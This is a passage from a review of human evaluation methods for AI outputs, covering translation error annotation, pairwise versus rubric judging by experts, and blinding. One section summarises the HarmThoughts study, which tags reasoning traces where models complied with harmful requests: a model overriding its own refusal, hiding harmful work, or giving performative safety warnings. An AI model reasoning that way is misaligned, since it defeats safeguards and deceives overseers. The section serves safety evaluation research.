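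With a weighted sum, enough minor errors can also outweigh a major one. If a single false assurance about safety should make an output lose, organizers could compare major errors first and use minor ones only to break ties. They can recompute the ranking with several weights in a few minutes to see whether the choice of weights changes it.

### Error Span Annotation

ESA, which drops error types and adds an overall score, avoids some of these problems. The score runs from 0 to 100, with descriptions at four points on the scale. For example, 33 means that some of the meaning survives but significant parts are missing. Annotators choose the score last, when they can see all the errors they marked.

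An overall score can reflect serious failures that a sum of penalties understates. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports that about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic in WMT's 2025 data were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Annotators were instructed to make one highlight in a translation that was in the wrong language and give it a score of 0. Under the MQM formula, one major error would have given such a translation a penalty of 5 points out of a possible 25.

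*Error Span Annotation* tested the ESA protocol on English-to-German translations from 12 machine systems and one human. Eight bilingual annotators used ESA, and ten translators then used it again on the same material. Ten MQM professionals marked errors in the same translations by type. The main comparison was with the system ranking from an earlier MQM campaign. ESA and the new MQM annotations each ordered 94.9% of the 78 system pairs the same way as that ranking, so ESA did as well as MQM even though the standard was itself based on MQM.

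The 32% time saving mentioned earlier is an average over annotators, who typically took 49 seconds per segment with MQM and 34 with ESA. Pooling all the annotations gives a saving of about 23%. The MQM professionals also earned twice as much per hour as the ESA annotators, so each segment cost roughly two and a half to three times as much with MQM.

The evidence on reliability is harder to interpret. *Error Span Annotation* found a correlation of 0.482 between the two ESA groups' scores, and 0.281 between the new MQM annotations and those from the earlier campaign. This comparison is unfair to MQM, because the earlier campaign used a different interface, showed the documents in a different order and marked several times as many errors. ESA also did better in a fairer test, in which the same annotators repeated their work two months later. The correlation with their earlier scores was 0.403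 for ESA and 0.189 for MQM.

Earlier results had favored MQM over plain scoring. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English in Freitag and colleagues' study. Agreement was significantly better than for scores without error marking. *Error Span Annotation* objects that such comparisons sort scores into bins, which favors protocols whose scores are already discrete. The two findings are compatible because ESA also has annotators mark errors before scoring.

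The repeated MQM annotations also show how consistently annotators assign types and severities. Two months later, the annotators' new marks overlapped with their old ones in only 29.3% of cases. The marks overlapped and had the same type in 18.9% of cases, and overlapped and had the same severity in 16.9%. So when annotators found the same error again, they gave it the same type about 65% of the time and the same severity about 58% of the time. About two thirds of the errors in that campaign were minor, so people assigning severities at random in that proportion would match 56% of the time.

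By this rough calculation, the severities were barely more repeatable than chance, while the types were somewhat more repeatable even though annotators had more options to choose from. The case for ESA therefore rests on its cost and the value of its overall score, not on evidence that severities are reliable and types aren't. Scores computed only from ESA's highlights and severities matched the earlier campaign less well than the scores annotators gave directly.

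In the attention test with random words, MQM annotators highlighted the damage in 76% of cases, compared with 56% for ESA annotators. The MQM annotators were specialists, so the difference may reflect their training more than the protocol. ESA annotators may also have felt less need to highlight the damage because they could lower the score instead. Missing 44% of obvious errors is a serious drawback for an evaluation that depends on the highlights, such as a search for unsafe steps in a reasoning trace.

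### Tags for reasoning traces

*HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) has the most detailed tag list for unsafe reasoning. It assigns one of 16 tags to every sentence in 1,018 reasoning traces in which open-weight models fully or partly complied with a harmful request. Ten tags are for harmful behavior. Some of these cover reasoning that leads a model to comply, such as "refusal suppression," where the model recognizes that it should refuse and overrides that judgment. Others cover carrying out the harmful task or hiding it. Three tags cover safety-preserving behavior, such as suggesting a safer alternative, and three are neutral.

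The tags describe what a sentence does in the trace, so annotators have to read the sentences around it. A statement that an activity is illegal counts as "risk acknowledgment" if a refusal follows, but as "performative safety" if the model goes on to give the harmful information. Kakkar and colleagues wrote short tests for pairs of tags that annotators might confuse. To distinguish planning a harmful task from supplying the knowledge for it, annotators ask whether the reader would lose any information if the sentence were deleted. A sentence about getting around an obstacle is "challenge engineering" if the obstacle stops the plan from working and "obfuscation" if the danger is getting caught.

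Eight annotators tested the list in two groups of four. The first group labeled 359 sentences from 7 traces and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. The second labeled 332 sentences from 6 traces and reached 0.80. This agreement is high for 16 tags, especially compared with the low agreement on translation errors.

However, the two groups' samples add up to 691 sentences from 13 traces. Kakkar and colleagues give the same totals for the sample they used to develop the tags, so the sentences are almost certainly the same ones. The tag list had already been revised several times to handle the difficult cases in those traces. New traces would contain difficult cases nobody had planned for, so agreement would probably be lower.

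The annotators had passed a screening test that focused on the most easily confused tags; 4 of the 12 candidates failed. After the researchers measured agreement, they and the annotators met to resolve their differences and refined the definitions again. The kappas therefore measure how consistently screened annotators applied an earlier version of the definitions. To find out how well the final list works, researchers would need to have new annotators apply it, without further changes, to new traces.

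A single kappa for the whole list is also a poor measure of agreement on rare tags. In the full dataset, 39% of sentences supply harmful knowledge, while only 0.5% are refusal suppression. At that rate, the 691 sentences would contain about four examples of the rarer tag. The annotators could have disagreed on all four without much effect on the overall kappa, although a model overriding its own refusal is one of the most important things for a safety evaluation to detect.

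After the human test, Kakkar and colleagues had an AI model label all 56,931 sentences in the dataset. They report that the model used the tags in similar proportions to those in the human sample. This similarity is weak evidence that the individual labels are right, because two annotators can use each tag equally often and still disagree on every sentence.

Agreement was much lower in an October 2026 study of logic, *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* Ozeki, Ando and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion follows from a premise, including many cases where formal logic and everyday judgment give different answers. In one case, the premise is "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" and the conclusion is that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. Standard logics of obligation accept this step, but most people would reject it.

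Two annotators read 34 reasoning traces from each of two related models, one trained for reasoning and one not. They labeled each whole trace as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. These labels describe a style of reasoning, not errors. Cohen's kappa was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.15 for the other, and much of the disagreement was between formal and mixed.

The annotators had also answered yes-or-no questions about each trace, including whether it contained explicit logical language and whether it explicitly appealed to everyday interpretation. Ozeki and colleagues used these answers to relabel the traces by a fixed rule. A trace with only logical cues became "formal," one with only everyday cues became "everyday," and one with both became "conflict." The kappa for the reasoning model rose to 0.48. The annotators had often noticed the same cues but combined them into different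 labels.

The improvement is promising but small. With 34 traces, a rise in kappa from 0.29 to 0.48 requires only about three to five more matching labels, depending on how much agreement chance would produce. For the model without reasoning training, kappa rose only from 0.15 to 0.19. Ozeki and colleagues attribute this to more ambiguous traces, which a better labeling scheme can't fix.

Organizers could try the same approach with reasoning errors. An annotator would say whether the premises are true, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether the argument depends on anything unstated. A fixed rule, rather than the annotator, would then choose between tags such as "invalid step" and "unsupported assumption." If two annotators' answers led to different tags, organizers could see which question they disagreed on.

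### When types are worth the cost

Error types add little if the only goal is to find out which output or method is better. ESA, which doesn't use error types, ranked translation systems as well as MQM did, and Freitag and colleagues got nearly the same ranking from major errors alone as from their full formula. A verdict with highlights and severities should usually be enough.

Tagging errors by type is useful when different errors call for different responses. In Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German data, the European Commission's system, eTranslation, ranked first of the seven machine systems on fluency but fourth on accuracy. Tohoku's system ranked first on accuracy but was average on fluency. eTranslation's developers would need to work on accuracy and Tohoku's on fluency, which an overall score couldn't have shown. Similarly, a calculator might help a model that makes many calculation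 errors, but it wouldn't help one that assumes independence without evidence.

For safety, error types can also show how a model arrives at harmful behavior. Kakkar and colleagues looked at the five sentences before the model first began carrying out a harmful task in each trace. In about 70% of cases, those sentences contained no warning, rationalization or overridden refusal. A step that set aside safety rules or justified compliance came first in about 25% of one model's traces, compared with 16% of another's, so a monitor that looks for such steps would have more of them to detect in the first model. These percentages depend on the AI's labels, including labels for some of the rarest tags.

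Even trained professionals don't apply every error type consistently. Using WMT's 2023 MQM data, Almaghout and colleagues measured how much the errors marked by human annotators overlapped. The F1 was 0.51 when any overlap counted. When the type also had to match, it was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.36 for omissions, 0.18 for grammar, 0.07 for terms that didn't fit the context and zero for the wrong level of formality. Agreement was generally lower for rarer types, so many of the tags in a long list can carry almost no information.

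For model reasoning, this favors a short list of tags and a pilot that reports agreement for each one. If annotators can't apply two tags consistently, organizers can merge them. *Error Span Annotation* notes that someone can classify the highlights later. Annotators could therefore mark every error and grade its severity first, and a smaller group of experts could then add types only to the major errors.

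## Comparing two outputs against judging each alone

An annotator can mark errors with one output on the screen or with two side by side. Two experiments, one with translators and one with lawyers, tested whether professionals judge better when they can compare outputs. Comparison gave better results in both, but the translators' agreement stayed low, and much of the lawyers' apparent success may reflect a preference for longer documents.

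### Translators with one translation or two

Song and colleagues had professional translators judge news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three formats. In pointwise MQM, the translators marked errors in one translation at a time. In side-by-side MQM, they marked errors while viewing two translations together. In the third format, they said whether one translation was better than the other, much better or about the same, without marking errors.

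The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats, so differences between translators can't explain the results. For each language pair, the researchers picked five pairs of translation systems that an automatic metric rated as similar in quality, because small differences are hardest to judge. To measure agreement, they reduced every judgment to a preference or a tie, which for the two MQM formats they based on the penalty scores.

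| Measure | Languages | Pointwise MQM | Side-by-side MQM | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| | English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations | Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | n/a |
| | English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | n/a |
| Ties | Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
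| | English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

The Chinese-to-English figures leave out one translator who marked far more errors than the others.

Agreement was higher in both side-by-side formats than in pointwise MQM, but it rose substantially only with side-by-side MQM for English to German. For the same languages, simply choosing the better translation produced almost no more agreement than pointwise MQM. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the side-by-side formats did not significantly increase agreement among these experts. Even the highest alpha was only 0.359, so a single translator's preference is weak evidence of which translation in a pair is better.

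The change in how translators handled shared errors was much larger. If two translations contain the same awkward word, a translator who marks it in one should also mark it in the other. Otherwise, only one translation loses points for it. With pointwise MQM, the Chinese-to-English translators marked such errors in both translations only about a quarter of the time. This inconsistency probably also explains why pointwise MQM produced so few ties, since it gave equally good translations different scores.

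Not all of this improvement came from seeing two translations together. The translators did the pointwise marking in 2023 for another project and the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had more experience and had already seen the same translations.

Consistency on shared errors also rose for pairs of systems that the translators never saw side by side, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese to English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' general standards, but another year of practice could have had the same effect. Pairs that the translators did see side by side started at nearly the same level and gained more, 41 percentage points for Chinese to English and 34 for English to German. The difference in gains gives a rough estimate of what direct comparison added, about 21 points for Chinese to English and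 16 for English to German.

Translators also marked more major accuracy errors in the Chinese-to-English translations when they worked side by side. They had previously tagged some of these as terminology or style errors. But when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 segments from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in 2023. An error that appears in only one of two translations is easier to notice, as in the filter example. For English to German, the mix of error types barely changed.

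The bare choice performed well when judged only on ranking systems. All three formats gave the same order for every Chinese-to-English pair. The bare choice reversed one English-to-German pair, but that difference was not statistically significant. Song and colleagues estimate that the bare choice costs about a third less than MQM. The bare choice also produced significant differences between systems (at the 5% level) in eight of the ten pairs, compared with six for each MQM format. This doesn't prove greater accuracy, because a shared preference for something superficial would also produce clear winners.

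The advantage in agreement was smaller for long segments. In the shortest third of the Chinese-to-English segments, which averaged 13 words, alpha was 0.315 for side-by-side MQM and 0.218 for pointwise MQM. In the longest third, which averaged 53 words, side-by-side MQM did slightly worse, at 0.171 compared with 0.202. For the longest English-to-German segments, agreement was still slightly higher with side-by-side MQM than with pointwise MQM, but it was lower with the bare choice. These groups contain only 34 to 74 segments each, so the figures are noisy, but they are still a reason for caution about reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of words.

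### Fewer marks with more outputs in view

Zouhar and colleagues avoided the one-year gap by testing all their layouts in the same campaign. Their professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100, with one, two, three or four translations on the screen. Each translator worked with all four layouts in random order.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Seconds per marked error | Gap between two annotators' scores |
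|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 40.5 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 42.2 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 38.2 | 19.0 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at a time, because this setup was the fastest and produced the least disagreement. With two translations, annotators finished each segment 29% faster than with one, but they marked about a third fewer errors, and the time per marked error did not fall. They were also less consistent when they scored the same translation twice. Their two scores differed by an average of 14.1 points, compared with 9.7 when they saw one translation at a time.

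Scores also rose for every system when annotators saw two translations instead of one. The lowest-scoring system went from 58.0 to 68.7. Annotators may have missed errors because they had more text to check, or dropped weak objections after seeing a second translation make the same choice, but the study doesn't show which.

An experiment with AI judges suggests that comparing two outputs may both help and hurt error marking. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) had three models mark translation errors with one translation in view and then with two, and compared their marks with those of human annotators. With two translations, a larger share of the models' marks were correct, but the models found fewer of the errors. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, precision rose from 49.1% to 53.7% and recall fell from 38.9% to 32.5%. But all three models got better at ranking translations by accuracy and fluency.

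Song and colleagues' Chinese-to-English translators also marked fewer errors overall when they worked side by side, averaging 2,642 each compared with 2,936 when they judged each output alone, though they found more major accuracy errors. Both averages include the unusually strict translator. Comparison therefore seems more suited to choosing the better output than to finding every error. Fewer marks could be a serious problem in a safety evaluation that looks for any dangerous step.

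### Lawyers choosing between outputs or scoring them

Yang and colleagues compared choices between outputs with rubric scores in legal work. They took 30 tasks from a collection that former corporate lawyers had written for Harvey, a legal AI company. One task was to read a complaint and draft questions for a first interview with the defendant.

Legal documents like these have no answer key, so the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the outputs. They instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance. An evaluation method succeeds in this experiment if its results match the intended order.

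The 51 practicing lawyers who took part had a median of 10 years' experience. They alternated between two methods from task to task and never used both on the same task. For a rubric task, they scored an output from each of the three levels against criteria written by legal experts. For a comparison task, they saw the three possible pairs and chose the better output in each, with no ties allowed. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices.

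| Measure | Rubric | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Share of individual comparisons that favored the output meant to be better | 0.542 | 0.669 |
| Median minutes per judgment | 4.73 | 1.92 |

For rubrics, an individual comparison means checking which of two outputs the same lawyer scored higher, with a tie counted as half.

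Both rows describe the same judgments, but the gap between the methods looks very large in the first and modest in the second, partly because the measures use different scales. Random guessing would give a rank correlation of about 0 but would get half of the individual comparisons right. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect result is 100%, the individual choices reached 34% and the rubric scores 8%.

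The rest of the difference comes from pooling choices, which makes the majority right more often than a single choice. Each task has three pairs of quality levels, and each pair received an average of 17 choices. If the lawyers judge independently and each choice has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if the chance is 54.2%.

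The results were close to this simple calculation. Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores and pooled the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts them into a score for each quality level. The pooled choices put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, compared with 57% for the averaged rubric scores.

The 0.908 result is more relevant to someone ranking models over many tasks with many annotators. A single lawyer comparing one pair of outputs will favor the one meant to be worse about a third of the time, which matters more to someone relying on that one opinion. A safety reviewer deciding whether to trust a particular reasoning trace is usually in that position.

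Adding more annotators would not necessarily fix the rubrics. Yang and colleagues explain that the average rubric score settles on whatever the rubric measures, which may not match the intended order. In about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, outputs from two different quality levels received the same points.

One explanation is that the rubrics missed real differences in quality. Another is that the outputs did not differ much on the points a lawyer would need. Telling a model to write "good" instead of "excellent" work doesn't guarantee a worse document. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the variation realistic, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preferred the "excellent" output to the "good" one in only 69 of 100 comparisons. The researchers had made the differences subtle so that choosing would not be too easy.

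The experiment also changed two things at once. The lawyers who used rubrics saw one output at a time and scored it on separate criteria, while those who chose between two outputs judged each as a whole. A third group that gave each output a single overall score would have shown which change mattered. Song and colleagues' comparison of two MQM formats comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing a second output, and there alpha rose by only 0.03 and 0.12.

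The time saving depends on how many outputs there are. Three outputs require either three rubric scores or three pairwise choices, and the choices are much faster. With six outputs, comparing every pair takes 15 choices, or about 29 minutes at the median speed, while scoring each output takes about 28 minutes. With more than six, organizers would have to compare only some of the pairs to save time.

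### Reversing which output is longer

The lawyers may have chosen quickly and successfully partly because the better output was usually easy to spot by its length. In 99.3% of the comparisons, the output meant to be better was the longer one, and excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. A tendency to choose the longer output could account for much of the lawyers' success, though they clearly did not choose it every time, or they would have been right far more often than 66.9%.

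To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent output from each pair and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that reversed the difference in length. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,200, the target for the new version would be 2,800.

The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs. After the reversal, they preferred it in 43.7%. Yang and colleagues then split the original advantage into a part associated with length (*L*) and a part due to everything else (*Q*), in percentage points:

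before: 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after: 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0, so length is associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage above chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

Under this model, the lawyers would choose the excellent output 57% of the time if both outputs were equally long, a little above the 54.2% that the rubrics achieved. Most of the advantage of choosing between outputs over using rubrics in individual judgments could therefore depend on length. However, the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and nobody tested how the rubric scores would change if the lengths were reversed.

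Yang and colleagues caution against calling this a length bias. Good legal work often must cover exceptions and competing interpretations, which takes space. The rewritten version of the weaker output may contain useful analysis that the original lacked. In that case, a lawyer who switched to it may have been right, and the "excellent" label would no longer identify the better document. The calculation also assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting the weaker output changed nothing else that mattered.

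In the original data, the lawyers chose as intended in 64.0% of comparisons when the difference in length was in the smallest quarter, and in 65.7% when it was in the largest. They may have responded to which output was longer, with little regard for how much longer it was. This would fit a rule of thumb better than a careful assessment of the extra material, although very long additions might also contain more padding.

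Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested sensitivity to irrelevant features more directly, but with AI judges instead of people. They rewrote answers that a judge had rejected, making them sound more confident, wordier or more flattering while trying to keep their quality the same. This reversed about 35% of the judges' choices in direct comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. In another test, where two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

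The judges were old open-weight models, so these rates may not apply to newer models or to people. The human translators in Song and colleagues' study declared more ties, not fewer, when they compared outputs directly. But the result fits a plausible account of the lawyers' choices. Comparison makes any difference between two outputs easier to see, whether or not it matters. Comparison will therefore seem most effective when the better output also differs in some obvious way, as it did in almost every pair the lawyers saw.

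### What a choice leaves out

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares pairwise choices with ratings from the same 15 art experts on 150 Chinese paintings. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique, and chose between pairs of paintings on the same qualities.

Rankings built from the choices agreed with each other more closely than rankings built from the ratings. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made about 12 times as many choices as ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that choices still produced closer agreement when they used equal numbers of each.

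The researchers could not use the choices alone to place paintings on the 1-to-5 scale or to compare a landscape with a figure painting, so they used ratings that the experts largely agreed on as fixed points. Two ways of turning the choices into scores gave results that differed by an average of 0.16 points with these ratings and 0.28 points without them.

Safety evaluations often need an absolute standard, because the less dangerous of two dangerous answers still wins a comparison. Organizers can have experts score each output, as Zouhar and colleagues did, or answer yes or no to whether each is acceptable. Other outputs on the screen can influence these scores, but the effect was small in translation, where seeing a stronger translation alongside lowered a translation's score by about half a point out of 100.

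A choice also doesn't show what the expert based it on. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts, mostly computer scientists, rank long AI-written research reports, three at a time. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own ratings of how relevant and complete the reports were, while another's depended more on whether the citations supported the claims. Two such experts could choose the same report for different reasons.

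Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall rankings are useful for comparing systems, but not for judging a single report or a particular aspect of quality. For those purposes, experts need to assess each aspect explicitly. This supports using rubrics, and the lawyers' results don't contradict it. Even a rubric that ranks outputs poorly can show that an output left out a required warning, and someone else can check this later.

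### When marking is worth the time

The extra work can roughly double the time an evaluation takes. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also flagged irrelevant passages, rated how complete each report was and checked the citations for several claims. Long reasoning traces are more like these reports than like a paragraph of translation, so this doubling is a more realistic guide to the time needed than the savings Song and colleagues estimated.

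For ranking models over many tasks, that time is probably better spent collecting more choices. In Song and colleagues' study, choices without error marking gave nearly the same system rankings as full error marking, and Yang and colleagues' results show how much pooling can achieve when individual judgments are only somewhat better than chance. Organizers should first check whether one model's outputs are consistently longer, because pooling would strengthen a shared preference for length just as effectively.

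Highlights and tags are worth the effort when someone will act on the specific errors. If both answers to the filter question wrongly assumed independence, annotators who only picked a winner would choose the better-written one, and the result would not show the shared mistake. Side-by-side marking would record the mistake in both answers, and the translators' results suggest that annotators would treat it more consistently than if they saw the answers separately. Highlights would also help organizers check whether annotators preferred the longer output for useful material or for padding.

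A reasonable compromise is to collect choices on every pair and detailed marks on a smaller set. That set should include pairs where experts disagree and pairs where a wrong choice would have serious consequences. It should also include a random sample, since experts can agree on a winner and miss the same error. When the aim is to find every unsafe step, annotators could mark each output alone before they see the pair, then add or correct marks after comparing. This would take longer but would protect against the drop in marks that Zouhar and colleagues observed.

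Neither of the two main experiments had experts tag errors while comparing reasoning traces. Song and colleagues' translators tagged errors in short passages with an original to check against, and Yang and colleagues' lawyers compared long documents without marking errors. A pilot could test this by planting errors in reasoning traces and having experts mark some traces alone and others in pairs. It should measure how many planted errors the experts find as well as how often they agree, because a method can improve agreement while causing experts to miss more errors.

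## Hiding which method produced which output

An annotator's opinion of a model, or of AI in general, can affect their verdict, so organizers try to hide where each output came from. Removing a name is easy, but formatting and phrasing may still reveal the model, and removing those clues can change what the annotator is supposed to judge.

### How labels change judgments

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people in the US rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false dilemma or a hasty generalization. Each participant saw either one authorship label on every comment or no labels. Whatever the label, humans had written all the comments with AI assistance.

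| Label | Average logic rating of fallacious comments (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged 3.84 and received similar ratings under every label. Without a label, readers rated these comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones. When the label said "human," the gap shrank to about 0.5, so the label made readers worse at telling bad arguments from good ones. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which may mean that they read less critically.

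The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so the problem here was too much trust in humans rather than distrust of AI. This bias matters most when an evaluation compares models with human experts.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) found that authorship labels also affect choices between two texts. The researchers used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of them. Each of 556 participants saw five pairs and chose the passage that better matched the intended style. Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped.

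Swapping the labels moved choices by 13.7 percentage points, enough to change the study's conclusion about which writer was better. Readers who saw no labels significantly preferred GPT-4, while readers who saw correct labels had no clear preference. Part of the effect may come from Queneau's reputation, because the human label named him. Haverals and Martin got similar results with plainer labels, but they tested those only on AI judges.

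Neither experiment used expert judges of model reasoning or compared the names of two models. There is less evidence from experts. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicians asked three AI tools 25 clinical questions and rated the answers, knowing which tool had written each one. They later rated AI and human answers to 25 new questions without knowing the source. The AI answers received a median rating of 4 out of 5 in both stages.

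This result is weak evidence that experts can ignore labels. The two stages used different questions, and in the first stage the physicians had steered the conversations, with up to ten questions per case. The researchers estimated that if ratings varied widely, the study could reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more on the five-point scale.

### What to hide and what to randomize

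| Possible source of bias | What organizers can do |
|---|---|
| Names of models, methods and authors | Call the outputs A and B, and store the key where annotators can't open it |
| File names and metadata | Rename the files and clear the author and software fields |
| Self-references | Delete the model's name and phrases such as "I am an AI" |
| Formatting habits | Display every output in the same font and layout |
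| Left-right position | Put each method on each side equally often |
| Task order | Shuffle the tasks separately for each annotator |
| Source of error marks during adjudication | Hide which person or model made each mark |

*A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) follows several of these steps with AI judges. It removes identifying text and, where possible, stylistic markers, shuffles the answers separately for each judge, and stores the key linking answers to models elsewhere. The same procedure would work with human judges.

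Task order matters because annotators get tired and may become stricter or more lenient as they go. If all the comparisons involving one model come last, that model's results will reflect those changes. Annotators also learn the patterns in a model's outputs, so by the fiftieth task they may recognize a model they couldn't identify in the first, even with its name hidden.

Adjudication needs blinding for the same reason the original judgments do. Someone who sees that a physicist marked step 4 and an AI marked step 7 may side with the physicist without checking either step. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, the lead author resolved disagreements without knowing who had made which judgment.

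When human work is among the outputs, its author shouldn't judge it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) both compare excerpts by trained writers with AI versions. The writers also judged excerpts, but never their own. In the second study, the researchers never told judges whether any text came from a human or an AI.

Organizers can also hide the study's purpose. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* points out that this may limit the effect of participants' expectations even if they correctly guess which diet they are on. Similarly, an annotator who recognizes a model but doesn't know that the organizers hope it will win has one less reason to favor it.

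### Left-right position

People seem to favor one side only slightly. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected judgments from at least three annotators for most pairs of AI responses. The annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may have favored whichever response they read last, but stronger models may also have supplied the second response more often.

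The annotators' helpfulness scores showed a similar gap, with the second response scoring higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This is consistent with a real difference in quality, but the annotators had both responses available when they gave those scores, so position could also have affected them. Randomizing the positions would have separated the two explanations.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people chose the second response almost exactly half the time in a dataset with randomized positions. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual evaluation, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the options swapped, and human annotators gave consistent answers more than 90% of the time on average. Position probably didn't cause all of the remaining inconsistency, since people also change their minds when they see the same pair twice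 in the same order.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) reports an order bias of 20% for crowd workers, but this may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than a pull toward one side. The figure is how often a worker picks one particular side, such as the first, in both orders, and someone who guesses will do that about 25% of the time.

None of these studies had experts compare long reasoning traces, where position might matter more. An expert who has worked through the problem while reading the first output may spot errors in the second more easily, or may be too tired to look for them.

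Randomizing the order takes little effort and protects against either possibility. Suppose two methods are equally good, but annotators choose the second output 53% of the time, the rate in Wang and colleagues' data when undecided cases are excluded. A method that always appears second will win 53% of its comparisons. If it appears second half the time, it will win 53% of those comparisons and 47% of the others, for an average of 50%.

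Randomizing the sides corrects the win rate, but some individual verdicts will still depend on position. Flipping a coin for each pair can also leave a small study unbalanced. With 30 pairs, there is about a 10% chance that one method will appear on the same side at least 20 times. Assigning exactly half the pairs to each order avoids this imbalance. Repeating a few pairs with the sides swapped, as *PARIKSHA* did, shows how much position affects the verdicts.

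### GDPval, a large blinded comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much effort large-scale blinded expert comparison takes and how hard full blinding is. Professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. They needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of those who applied to contribute tasks.

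For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI had other experts from the same occupations compare AI work with the human expert's work. Each grader saw the request and its reference files, ranked two or more unlabeled outputs, and explained the ranking in detail. OpenAI collected three outputs from each model for each task, and three graders judged each output.

Each task had nine comparisons, for a total of 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so evaluating one model required around 2,000 hours of expert work. The first time a grader judged a given task, it took an average of 109 minutes, roughly a quarter of the about 404 minutes a professional took to do the task from scratch.

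Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, and its work beat or tied with the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. OpenAI ran the study, so a competitor's model coming first is somewhat reassuring.

Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This measure gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and two graders drawn from the same pool would score at least 50% on it by chance. After a correction like the one in Cohen's kappa, agreement is therefore at most about 0.42:

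(0.708 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.42

The true figure is probably lower, because chance agreement rises when one side usually wins. GPT-4o beat the human only 12.5% of the time, and if there were no ties, two graders who each picked it at random that often would agree on 78% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models and attributed this to clearer differences in quality, but chance probably accounts for some of it.

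Losing a comparison didn't always mean the work was bad. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work "acceptable but subpar." About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic," including roughly 3% "catastrophic." In 23%, the reviewer preferred GPT-5's work.

The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content, and they acknowledge that graders may have been able to infer the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. There were probably other clues. For example, more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, so a grader who saw several might have learned to recognize the model.

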